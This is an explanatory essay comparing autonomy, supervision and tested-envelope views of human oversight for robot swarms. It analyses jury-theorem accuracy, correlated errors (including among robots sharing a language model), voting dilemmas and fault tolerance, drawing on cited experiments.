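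Another argument for leaving the swarm alone is that an operator who can overrule all fifty robots becomes a single point of failure in a system designed to have none. She could mistakenly send the whole swarm into the wrong building, while a broken robot affects only its neighbours. Cody and colleagues note that other researchers have discussed leaving decisions to the collective as a way to reduce the impact of human error. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues look for a compromise in which the operator has enough influence to keep the mission on course and the swarm still tolerates faults.

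Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They establish that a swarm can decide without supervision and that supervision is often impractical, but someone could accept both claims and still decide not to send the swarm. The argument also needs the premise that sending an unsupervised swarm is better than the alternatives, even counting the harm from wrong choices. That premise is easy to accept when no radio signal can get through the rubble and no human team can reach the survivors, but much harder to accept for a swarm that carries weapons.

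Reina recommends unsupervised swarms only for inaccessible places. Zakir and colleagues concede that robustness to malfunctions, cyberattacks and changing environments is crucial for safe deployment, and that the field has not yet fully addressed it.

### The supervision view: keep a person able to approve or veto

1. A person has information and purposes that the robots' sensors and rules leave out.
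2. A person makes different mistakes from the robots, and can therefore catch errors that the robots share.
3. Only a person can answer for harm.
4. So a person should be able to approve or veto every consequential decision.

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, grants that people mostly expect swarms to operate autonomously, but gives three reasons why an operator can be beneficial or even necessary. She can recognise the swarm's shortcomings and make up for them. She may have "out of band" information, which never reaches the robots, such as a neighbour's report that the eastern block has stood empty since the spring. And she can tell the swarm when the goals of the mission change, for example if her commander asks her to search the school first.

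Barca, who works for Australia's defence research organisation, gives much the same reasons and adds that a person can reason about unfamiliar situations and take responsibility for high-risk decisions. He describes the operator as a failsafe. Soorati, Naiseh and colleagues go further in *Enabling trustworthiness in human-swarm systems through a digital twin*, arguing that real-world applications are possible only with human supervision because swarms cannot make complex decisions.

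That last reason may not hold for long. Barca likewise doubts that fully autonomous swarms will soon cope with unstructured, changing environments, because they lack human-like general intelligence. But he takes this from the survey by Kolling and colleagues, which is more than ten years old. Better software could weaken the argument from complexity, but it would not affect the argument from outside information, since even a very capable robot has no access to what the neighbour said. Barca expects the operator's role to move to a higher level as swarms improve.

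The clearest example of premise 2 is the swarm's bias towards sites that are quick to reach, an error that comes from its own method. Cody and colleagues call this environmental bias and treat it as a major obstacle to accurate decisions when the best site is far away. It affects all the robots in the same direction even though each follows its rule correctly, so adding robots does not cancel it. An operator with a map does not have this particular bias.

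Their design also gives the operator a chance to intervene before the swarm moves. A robot in the deliberating swarm detects a quorum once it has received fifteen messages in a row from robots that are in the same state and support the same site. It then commits to the site and recruits others, and the swarm passes through a further stage before it starts to move. The operator can watch the swarm and issue simple commands to influence the decision when she thinks it necessary. She could also object between commitment and movement, if that interval is longer than she needs to understand the choice.

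But the premise holds only if the operator's mistakes differ from the robots', which depends on where she gets her information. If she relies only on the robots' readings, a flaw in their heat sensors will mislead her too. She would then be checking the swarm's conclusion against the same evidence that produced it. Her judgement is a separate check because she also gets information from the camera and the neighbours.

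Premise 3 matters most for weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It* (2026), Burak Oktenli cites the guiding principles that states agreed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for these systems because a machine cannot be held to account. Oktenli also reports that Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, thinks human decision-making is no longer meaningful if people do not know how a machine reached its decision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that would keep the use of force under human control.

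But a person can answer for harm without having approved the act that caused it. A delivery company can be liable for a driver's accident even if no manager approved the turn that caused it. To derive a requirement for human approval or a veto from premise 3, the supervision view needs the stronger claim that people can properly answer only for decisions they had a real chance to stop. Moyes leans toward this claim. Carey agrees that commanders remain responsible but rejects the conclusion. In his view, an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds exercises no judgement, and her approval often just adds a human sign-off to the machine's choice.

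The conclusion also leaves open which decisions count as consequential, since fifty robots make thousands of small choices and nobody could approve them all. Somebody must also choose between approval and a veto, depending on whether a delay or a mistake would do more harm. For the trapped person under the eastern block, a twenty-minute wait could be worse than a mistake. A swarm of armed drones can usually wait, although a commander under attack might disagree.

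### The envelope view: rely on the swarm only within tested conditions

1. Engineers can test a swarm, including its emergent behaviour, as rigorously as they test other complex systems.
2. The results hold for the tasks and conditions that the tests covered.
3. People can judge the conditions of use carefully and in advance, even where they could not judge each decision as it happens.
4. So people may rely on the swarm's decisions inside a tested envelope, and should not rely on them outside it.

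This view began with the question of how to assure the dependability of a system built on swarm intelligence. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini raised it in *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* and proposed combining swarm research with the methods of dependable systems engineering. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) addressed the objection that a "dependable swarm" is a contradiction in terms because no engineer writes the swarm's overall behaviour into any part of it. They argued that such a swarm should in principle be no harder to validate than a conventional complex system, but admitted that most of the tools for doing so did not yet exist. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*, have since proposed an assurance process for emergent behaviour and explored it using the example of a swarm running a public cloakroom.

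Engineers also have to be clear about which kind of robustness they are testing. Winfield and Nembrini list five reasons why someone might call a swarm robust:

- It has no common point of failure.
- Its robots are simple and therefore reliable.
- It may tolerate noise and uncertainty in its surroundings.
- It may tolerate the failure of some robots.
- It may tolerate robots that fail in a way that works against the rest.

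Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A swarm that finds survivors after losing ten robots may still go wrong if two robots keep broadcasting a false reading.

Safety is a separate matter. Winfield and Nembrini define it as not doing the wrong thing, so engineers first have to list the wrong things a swarm might do. No formal method exists for this, so teams have to brainstorm and include even hazards that seem implausible. Premise 1 therefore depends partly on the engineers' imagination, because a test is unlikely to exist for a hazard nobody has thought of.

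*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before deploying a swarm. The first four ask whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone could analyse a failure, and whether users could prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six ask about physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, once for the individual robot and once for the swarm.

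They apply the checklist to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. Each robot is too small to damage a boat, but a hundred of them gathered in one spot might. Warehouse robots could each move safely but together block an exit. Testing robots one at a time would miss both dangers.

For the harbour, Hunt and Hauert suggest starting with pollutants that pose no safety risk and that a person can easily check. Before the swarm monitors dangerous pollutants, engineers would have to verify its behaviour formally or test it thoroughly in simulation and reality. Unsupervised use would begin where mistakes do little harm and expand as evidence accumulates. An operator could introduce her rubble robots the same way, starting with buildings that human teams will search anyway.

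*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. Before deployment, a group that includes community representatives, regulators and engineers may reject the idea. If the project goes ahead, the team assesses the risks, runs trials in simulation and with real robots, verifies the design and reviews the risks again. After deployment, a governance board that can require changes monitors the data closely for a probationary period. When unexpected behaviour is rare enough, the board switches to lighter oversight. A serious accident leads to an investigation and puts the swarm back on probation.

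Winfield and colleagues still call human monitoring, oversight and, if necessary, intervention essential. One of their fictional cases is a swarm of 30 large aircraft looking for forest fires over California for three months. They rate the risk that it puts out a fire without consent as high, since the fire could be a controlled burn or a barbecue, and they want human oversight before the aircraft engage. However well tested, a fire detector would not show whether somebody had lit the fire on purpose, which is the outside information the supervision view relies on.

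Approval would be impossible in another of their cases, where trillions of tiny robots search a patient's body for cancer cells. There they ask for markers that let a clinician monitor the treatment and a signal that stops the swarm and clears it from the body. The clinician could end the treatment but could not veto an attack on a single cell. Hauert, a co-author of both papers, still wants emergent behaviour to be open to human monitoring and control as well as validation (Hauert, 2026, *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*).

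Carey would have the envelope replace human approval of the decisions made inside it. He would tie a weapon's autonomy to certified ratings and to areas of the map that a commander opens for a limited time, with the limits loaded before launch. A person has time to make these choices deliberately and on the record, as premise 3 requires. This strongest form of the envelope view rests on a proposal in an opinion article rather than on the engineers who developed the testing methods. They treat a tested envelope as a condition for using a swarm at all, and the amount of supervision inside it depends on the use.

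Both versions assume that somebody or something will notice when the swarm leaves the envelope. A boundary on a map is fairly easy to enforce, because the robots can carry the map. Limits based on weather, smoke or unstable rubble are harder. If the operator's robots passed their tests on dry concrete but cannot detect rain, a limit to dry conditions will not be enforced.

### What the three views have in common

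Supporters of all three views accept that a swarm's decision emerges from local interactions, so nobody can check it by examining one robot. None of them wants a person to steer the robots individually. Barca, who argues for supervision, thinks people should ideally act as supervisors or teammates. All three groups leave people to choose the goal and decide whether to send the swarm, and expect communication links to fail in some of the places where swarms would be useful.

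They also agree that a human operator can make a swarm perform worse. Winfield and colleagues insist on human monitoring, but they mention neglect benevolence, the finding that a swarm can sometimes do better if its operator waits before intervening. No one claims that the evidence is complete. Supporters of autonomy acknowledge unsolved problems with faults and attacks, and Barca calls for more research on supervision over poor communication links.

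### Six questions on which they differ

The remaining disagreements come down to six questions. The table gives the answer that each view needs if its conclusion is to hold.

| Question | Autonomy view | Supervision view | Envelope view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a swarm judge better than its members? | Yes, by enough that a human check would add little | Not dependably, because robots can share an error | Yes, under conditions that engineers can identify |
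| What happens when some robots break? | The others compensate without help | Some faults mislead the swarm, and a person can notice in time | Engineers can find out how many faults of each kind the swarm tolerates |
| What happens when some robots are hijacked or deceived? | The others outvote or exclude them | A person with separate information can detect the deception | Engineers can anticipate the attacks and set limits accordingly |
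| Can anyone show reliability before deployment? | Yes, for the whole range of conditions the swarm may meet | Not well enough to make a human check unnecessary | Yes, within stated limits that the swarm or its users can recognise |
| Does a human supervisor improve the decision? | No, or too little to justify the delay | Yes, in the time available | Less than careful choice of the conditions of use does |
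| Who answers for a decision that no single robot made? | The people who built or deployed the swarm, though none of them approved the decision | A person who could have stopped it | The people who tested the swarm and set its limits |

An unfavourable answer would weaken some views more than others. The autonomy view is the most vulnerable on the first four questions, because nobody is there to correct a mistake and no limit keeps the swarm out of conditions it handles badly. If the answer on human supervisors were unfavourable, its supporters could fall back on Reina's position, which covers only places where supervision is impossible. They would still have to show that sending the swarm is better than sending nothing.

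The supervision view rests on the claims that supervisors improve decisions and that somebody must be answerable for them. Either claim could be false without the other. If supervisors turn out not to improve decisions, defenders can still appeal to accountability, but a veto would then serve to assign responsibility while causing delays and perhaps worse choices. If people can properly answer for a decision they had no chance to stop, supervision has to be justified by better decisions, and the case for it will vary with the task, the operator's information and the time she has.

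The envelope view depends on whether engineers can prove a swarm reliable before deployment. If they can show reliability only for a narrow range of conditions, supporters of this view can accept a narrow envelope, but it may be too small to be useful in a disaster. Hostile robots are a particular difficulty because attackers deliberately look for conditions that the engineers forgot to test.

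## Whether a swarm judges better than its members

The autonomy view rests on the assumption that a swarm judges so much better than any one robot that a human check would add little. Its main theoretical support is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

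For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right. For eleven robots that are each right 70% of the time, the terms from k = 6 to k = 11 are 0.132, 0.220, 0.257, 0.200, 0.093 and 0.020. They add up to 0.922, so the majority is right about 92% of the time. The theorem also implies that the majority does worse than a single robot when each robot is right less than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven would be right about 25% of the time.

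*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists two further conditions: there must be exactly two alternatives, and every member must pick one. Swarms often break these conditions, for instance when cross-inhibition leaves some robots undecided, and the robots don't count votes. The theorem is still a reasonable starting point, because simple local rules can have much the same effect as a vote. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) cites experiments on schooling fish in which the group's choice closely follows the majority's opinion, even though the fish may be unable to count votes. Independence is the condition that causes the most trouble for swarms.

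### What a shared mistake costs

Suppose that on one mission in ten, something misleads all eleven robots. For example, a pump still running in the basement of an empty block might give off heat and a regular knock that every robot mistakes for a survivor. On the other nine missions the robots err independently, as before. The swarm is then right on 0.9 × 0.922 = 83% of missions.

Adding robots raises the 0.922 towards 1 but leaves the 0.9 unchanged, so a swarm of any size is right at most 90% of the time. A swarm of 51 already reaches 89.9%. To do better, an engineer would have to deal with the pump, perhaps by adding a sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide. Even with this shared error, the swarm is much better than a single robot, which in this example is right only 63% of the time.

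*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As a group grows, its error rate approaches the probability of meeting circumstances in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies from one decision to the next:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between any two members' votes. At a correlation of 0.1, fifty robots are worth about eight and a half independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten.

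*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same quantity to estimate how often a majority of language-model agents is right. For fifty robots that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, the estimate is about 90%, compared with more than 99% for independent robots. But the method assumes that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve, and it fails badly when the robots sometimes err separately and sometimes all err together. In the pump example, where the correlation is about 0.19, it estimates 73% for a very large swarm, but the true figure is 90%. To work out a swarm's accuracy, an engineer therefore has to know what makes the robots err together, as well as how often pairs of them agree.

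### Why robots in a swarm rarely err independently

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never communicate may still not be independent, because their errors can have a common cause. That cause can be shared evidence, shared influences on how people think, or shared conditions such as noise or heat.

The robots in a swarm can easily make the same errors. They probably came from the same production run, so if one robot's heat sensor reads high when wet, the others' will too. They run the same program, so if its threshold is set too low to tell a warm radiator from a body, every robot will confuse the two. They also work in the same street, in the same dust and noise. Because they copy each other's opinions, their votes also depend directly on one another. Some of this follows from the design, since identical robots are easier to replace and the update rules work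 by copying.

The encyclopedia also describes a tension between independence and competence that affects how engineers should read their test results. Suppose a robot is right 70% of the time, averaged over many streets. That average might combine two kinds of street. In four-fifths of them the signs are fair and each robot is right 80% of the time, while in the rest the signs are misleading and each robot is right only 30% of the time. Within each kind, the robots may well err independently. A large swarm will then almost always be right in the fair streets and almost always wrong in the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy approaches 80%, slightly below the roughly 81% that eleven robots achieve.

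In a jury theorem that allows for this, a growing swarm's accuracy approaches the share of cases with helpful evidence plus half the share with neutral evidence. So two swarms whose robots are each right 70% of the time can approach 100% and 80% accuracy, and tests of single robots on a random mix of streets would not reveal the difference. To find it, the engineers would have to test each kind of street separately, which requires them to think of the kinds first. They can correct for a bias they know about, as Cody and colleagues tried to do for the pull of nearby sites, but this method does not protect against a bias nobody has noticed. On this question the envelope view has the best support so far, provided somebody can recognise a misleading street before the swarm goes in.

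### When a smaller group is more accurate

Kao and Couzin studied group decisions in which some information is common to the whole group and some is not. In their main model, each animal votes according to one of two cues, and the majority decides. Each animal samples one cue independently of the other animals, and that cue is right with probability r_L. The other cue looks the same to every animal and is right with probability r_H. Each animal uses the independent cue with probability p and the common cue otherwise.

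As a group grows, it is sure to approach perfect accuracy only if more than half its members have correct information from the independent cue, which requires p to be greater than 1/(2r_L). Below that value, a very large group is right as often as the common cue is.

Suppose three quarters of the robots in the street rely on sounds from their own patch of rubble, which point each robot to the right block 60% of the time. The other quarter follow a loud banging that the whole swarm can hear, which points to the right block 55% of the time. In a very large swarm, the local sounds lead 45% of all the robots to the right block. If the banging also comes from the right block, another 25% join them and the majority is right. If it comes from the wrong block, the 45% are outvoted. The swarm is therefore right 55% of the time, although only a quarter of its robots follow the banging.

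A single robot would be right 59% of the time, eleven robots 67% and 101 robots 62%. In a small group, a majority sometimes has correct local information by chance, even when the common cue is wrong. This happens less often as the group grows, because the share of robots with correct local information hardly varies in a large group.

Kao and Couzin then asked how often bigger groups are better. If r_L and p can take any value in their range with equal probability, groups improve steadily with size in 31% of cases. If animals always use the more reliable cue, the figure is 50%, and if they choose between the cues at random, it is zero. In a second model, the animals have one cue, but a shared condition such as a water current makes it more or less reliable for all of them at once. Larger groups are always better in one third of cases in this model, and in only 7.6% when the researchers combined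 both complications. These percentages are shares of the models' possible parameter values, so they can't be used to estimate how many real streets would be better served by a small swarm. They do show that an engineer has to check whether adding robots helps.

Unlike robots in a swarm, the animals in this model vote once without hearing each other. *The wisdom of stalemates* uses the same two cues but lets individuals exchange opinions before the group decides. In the examples it reports, this exchange made groups substantially more accurate than a simple majority vote, especially when there was a common cue, so copying does not always reduce accuracy. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that dividing a group into modules makes it behave like a smaller group. This loses information but can help when a common cue would otherwise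 dominate. A designer might therefore keep fifty robots for coverage and let them deliberate in several small teams. Both results come from models of animal groups, however, and would need testing on robots.

### How honeybees combine copying with inspection

Honeybees copy each other a great deal and still usually choose the best nest site. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, note that communication can help a group pool its information but can also amplify errors. They simulated each bee separately in a computer model and concluded that the bees' reliability comes from a particular combination of dependence and independence. Galla (2010), in *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*, restates this as a claim that the bees need both dependence and independence to agree on the best site,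 and offers a simpler version of the model that can be solved mathematically.

The bees depend on each other in deciding where to look, because a scout is more likely to visit a site that many others advertise. But each scout judges the site independently, inspecting it herself before she dances for it. Scouts that ignored each other's dances could go on advertising different sites and never agree, while the inspections provide a check on overestimates that could otherwise spread through the colony. In the robot program that Valentini and colleagues based on the bees, the robots also influence where others look, but each robot judges the site for itself.

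This arrangement removes errors that arise by chance in a single visit. It does much less to correct the error caused by the pump in the basement, because each robot that goes to check will hear the knocking, make the same mistake, and return to advertise the block at length. Separate inspections produce independent errors only if whatever misleads one robot is unlikely to mislead the next.

### When chance discoveries favour the worse option

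A swarm can also go wrong when its robots judge quality fairly but come across the worse option more often. *Bio-inspired decision making in swarms under biases from stubborn robots* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 simulated Kilobots on a floor of 800 cells, using 50 runs of 110 minutes for each setting. Individual robots made very noisy estimates. In the simplest version of the task, one colour covered 52% or 55% of the floor, and each robot had to estimate that share from the cells it happened to cross.

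The researchers also ran a version in which the floor supplied a noisy quality score for each colour. This let them make the better colour the rarer one, separating a colour's quality from how easy it was to find.

With the voter rule, a small share of independent updates, in which a robot adopts the colour of the cell beneath it, was enough to stop the swarm from choosing the better option. In one setting, the worse option was 92% as good as the better one, and 5% of updates were independent. The swarm split evenly when about three quarters of those independent updates favoured the worse option, which is fewer than four in every hundred updates overall. The same deadlock appears in the researchers' equations for an infinitely large swarm, so more robots would not have resolved it.

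Cross-inhibition did not deadlock under this bias, but it sometimes settled on the worse option. In swarms without independent updates, groups of 200 made this error less often than groups of 50 when the worse option was 82% as good as the better one. The simulations therefore support the claim that larger numbers correct for noise, but they also show that a small, consistent bias can keep a swarm from choosing the better option even when its members mostly behave as they should. Deliberate deception can produce the same kind of bias.

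### Fewer links and faster adaptation

Even a correct decision can go out of date when the options change. *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and Marshall, 2021) reports the experiment that Reina described for general readers, in which 50 Kilobots had to keep track of changing options. With each of the several voter-rule behaviours tested, the swarm adapted better when each robot had fewer communication links, either because its communication range was shorter or because the robots were further apart. The result held in equations, simulations and physical robots.

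The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of drones monitoring a forest fire that suddenly changes direction. At first, only the drones near the new front can see the change. If each drone communicates with fewer others, the majority with outdated information is less able to override the drones that saw it.

Giving the robots a longer communication range to keep the swarm better informed could therefore make it slower to change its choice. The experiment measured adaptation to new conditions, so it does not show that fewer links make a swarm more accurate when nothing changes. The researchers expect the result to hold for systems based on the voter rule, but swarms with other rules remain untested.

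### Robots that share a language model

If every robot runs the same language model, the robots share another cause of error. Nobody seems to have measured this in a physical swarm, but several recent tests compare the mistakes of different language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Two related models from Meta's Llama family did so 97% of the time. Another pair, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so replacing a swarm's model with a better one could reduce its mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

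Using models from different developers may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture may be responsible. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which makes the exact figures less certain.

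*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the most direct test of voting. Fifteen models answered legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors. Weaker models could account for some of the gap, since the jury theorem assumes equal competence, but independent errors would have been spread over more of the wrong options.

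How engineers set up the copies also matters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether a model tends to get particular questions right or wrong together. Ali found no such pattern within one model when it drew each answer independently, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Engineers could avoid that source of correlation by varying the seed and the examples from robot to robot. This would not correct an error that every copy shares, however. If the model treats knocking as a sign of a survivor, all fifty robots will still mistake the knocking pump for one.

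The tests used written questions. Robots in different places receive different sensor readings, so their errors should be less alike than those measured in the tests. Still, the evidence does not justify counting fifty copies of a model as fifty independent judges.

### Voting on connected questions

When a swarm has to answer several connected questions instead of one, a majority vote on each can produce inconsistent answers even if every robot's own answers are consistent. Suppose three robots must decide whether to cross a bridge to reach the street. They all agree that they should cross if the road is clear and the bridge is sound, and otherwise stay.

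| | The road is clear | The bridge is sound | So cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Robot 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three think the road is clear and two think the bridge is sound, yet two of the three vote against crossing. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. Christian List, a co-author of the honeybee study, and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method, including simple majority voting, can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, count all voters equally, treat all statements alike, and still always give a complete and consistent set of answers. Adding robots does not remove the problem, since a swarm of fifty-one could split into the same three camps, with seventeen robots in each.

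A designer can have the robots vote on each of the two reasons and use the results to choose the action, or have them vote on the action alone. The choice affects how often the swarm makes each kind of mistake. Assume that each robot is right about each reason 70% of the time and that all errors are independent. When the road is clear and the bridge is sound, three robots cross 61% of the time if they vote on the reasons and just under half the time if they vote on the action. When the road is clear but the bridge is unsound, they wrongly cross 17% of the time if they vote on the reasons and 11% if they vote on the action. Voting on the action is the more cautious method here, so it suits a swarm for which a wrong crossing would do more harm than a needless wait.

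It also leaves the operator without a consistent explanation. If her tablet shows that most robots judge the road clear and most judge the bridge sound, but the robots stay where they are, she may conclude that they have malfunctioned and order them across.

### What an observer can learn from a strong majority

If robots vote independently, the majority's lead in votes is a good guide to whether it is right. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, and if neither option was more likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of the lead, where p is each robot's chance of being right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After a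 vote of eight to six, the chance is 84.5%. It would be the same after a vote of 26 to 24, because the lead is also two.

Some dissent is normal even in a very good group. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will disagree with it in about 61% of votes. An operator who sees two or three robots heading the wrong way has no reason to suspect a fault from that alone.

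When robots can share an error, a unanimous vote may be a sign that they are wrong. In the pump example, all eleven robots are wrong on the 10% of missions with a pump. On the other missions, each robot is independently right 70% of the time, so all eleven are right only about 2% of the time. A unanimous vote is therefore right only about 15% of the time, compared with almost 99% for a vote of eight to three.

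Real missions would also include easy cases, in which clear signs lead every robot to the right block. If 30% of missions were easy and 10% still had a pump, a unanimous vote would be right about 76% of the time. Adding robots would not improve this figure, which depends almost entirely on how common easy sites are compared with misleading ones. The operator can't see that ratio on her screen, so she would need records from earlier missions in similar streets that include the survivors' actual locations.

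Her screen also shows opinions that the robots have already exchanged. The majority rule and cross-inhibition can turn a small early lead into a large majority, so a majority of 45 robots out of 50 may have started as 27. A strong majority is good evidence that the robots will act together, but it adds little to what their first readings showed. Zakir and colleagues suggest that the voter rule has an advantage when robots report to a human, because a slim majority or a long delay can indicate that the options are hard to tell apart. They recommend cross-inhibition for swarms that must act without human intervention, since it produces a clear majority even when the options are close. An observer of such a swarm therefore can't use the size of the majority to judge how difficult the choice was.

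Engineers could recover some of this information by recording each robot's opinion before it hears from the others. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often a group splits with how often it would split if its members judged independently. If a swarm's first opinions split less often than that, and neither easy sites nor differences in accuracy between robots explain the shortfall, the robots probably share a source of error. Engineers would then have reason to look for something like the pump before counting fifty matching votes as fifty pieces of evidence, although the comparison would not identify the cause.

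## What happens when some robots break

Designers expect a swarm to survive breakdowns because no robot is essential. If ten of the operator's fifty robots stop working, the other forty can still search. However, the broken robots could still interfere with the working ones.

Winfield and Nembrini examined the claim fault by fault, for a swarm whose robots stay together by radio, move towards a beacon and surround it. They listed six faults that one or a few robots might develop, and worked out how each would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect, such as a robot wandering off, and six were serious. In all six, a robot stopped moving while its radio kept working. The others still treat such a robot as a member of the group and try to stay near it, so it holds the swarm in place. A total loss of power disables the whole robot but harms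 the swarm least, because the others steer around it.

The dangerous case is therefore partial failure, in which a fault disables part of a robot while the rest of it keeps influencing the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, but one of their formulas gives a less comforting picture. Let p₁ be the probability that a robot has lost only its motors, and p₆ the probability that it is completely dead. The reliability of a swarm of N robots is then

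R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ.

The first term is the probability that no robot has become an anchor, and the second is the probability that every robot is dead. Adding robots reduces the second term, which soon becomes negligible, but it also reduces the first. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the most reliable swarm has three robots, and a swarm of fifty has a reliability of 95%. The researchers warn against reading much into this result, because the formula assumes that a single anchor always defeats the swarm, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

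### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. Each robot flashes infrared light that its neighbours can detect. If a robot has gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, it turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre, which keeps the group together.

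A robot can tell whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not which direction the light comes from. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow do. This difference moves the group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, but only if the group has at least five robots.

The researchers shut down one or two robots completely or stopped only their motors. They measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of these robots, with ten runs for each condition. The baseline is the time the rest of the swarm would need to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the others down.

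| Failure | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot, complete | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots, complete | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s | not given |

One completely failed robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is well within the variation between runs. One robot whose motors alone had failed delayed it by about nine minutes, too much to attribute to chance. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and even then as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. The autonomy view depends on the other robots compensating for a breakdown without help. In this experiment, they did so for complete failures, but not reliably for two partial ones.

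Partial failure may also be more common than one would expect. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let four e-puck robots drive until their wheels stopped. The robots' lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. A robot with a draining battery can therefore anchor the swarm for nearly half an hour before it becomes a harmless obstacle.

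### How many robots have to keep working

If a swarm needed only one working robot, its reliability would be 1 − pᴺ, where N is the number of robots and p is the probability that a given robot has failed. But the beacon swarm needs at least five, so Bjerknes and Winfield treat it as a "k-out-of-N" system, one that works while at least k of its N parts work.

To derive the formula, suppose that each robot is equally likely to fail in any minute, however long it has been running. If its mean time before failure is T, the probability that it still works after time t is r = e^(−t/T). If robots also fail independently, the probability that exactly i of them are working is the number of ways to choose those i robots, multiplied by rⁱ for the working ones and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for the broken ones. Adding up every case with enough working robots gives

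R(t) = Σ [N! / (i!(N − i)!)] × rⁱ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N.

Bjerknes and Winfield had no systematic failure data for e-pucks. They took T = 480 minutes from a study that had followed 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. With N = 10 and k = 5:

- After 100 minutes, r is 0.812 and the swarm's reliability is about 99.5%.
- After 300 minutes, r is 0.535. The terms from i = 5 to i = 10 are 0.240, 0.230, 0.152, 0.065, 0.017 and 0.002, which add up to about 71%.

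The simpler formula would have given 99.95% at 300 minutes, so the result depends heavily on how many robots the task is assumed to need. Spare robots greatly improve reliability in this model. A swarm of twenty is 99.8% reliable after 300 minutes if five robots are still enough.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

That last result assumes that broken robots do no harm, so Bjerknes and Winfield extended the model to the worst case, in which every failure affects only the motors.

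A larger swarm takes longer to escape from an anchor because it has further to go before its last robot is clear and it moves more slowly. Its diameter is proportional to √N, where N is the number of robots, and its speed is proportional to 1/√N. The time to get clear is half the diameter divided by the speed, so it is proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so the model predicts 87.9 seconds per robot, or about 59 minutes for a swarm of forty. A larger swarm also has more robots that can fail.

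The researchers also raised k to 90% of the swarm, because ten robots always escaped from one anchor but not always from two. Reliability is then the probability that no more than a tenth of the robots fail in the time the swarm needs to escape. It is about 97% for ten robots, 89% for twenty and 51% for forty, and would be about 27% for a swarm the size of the operator's. If the robots lasted three times as long, a swarm of seventy would have a reliability of about 90%.

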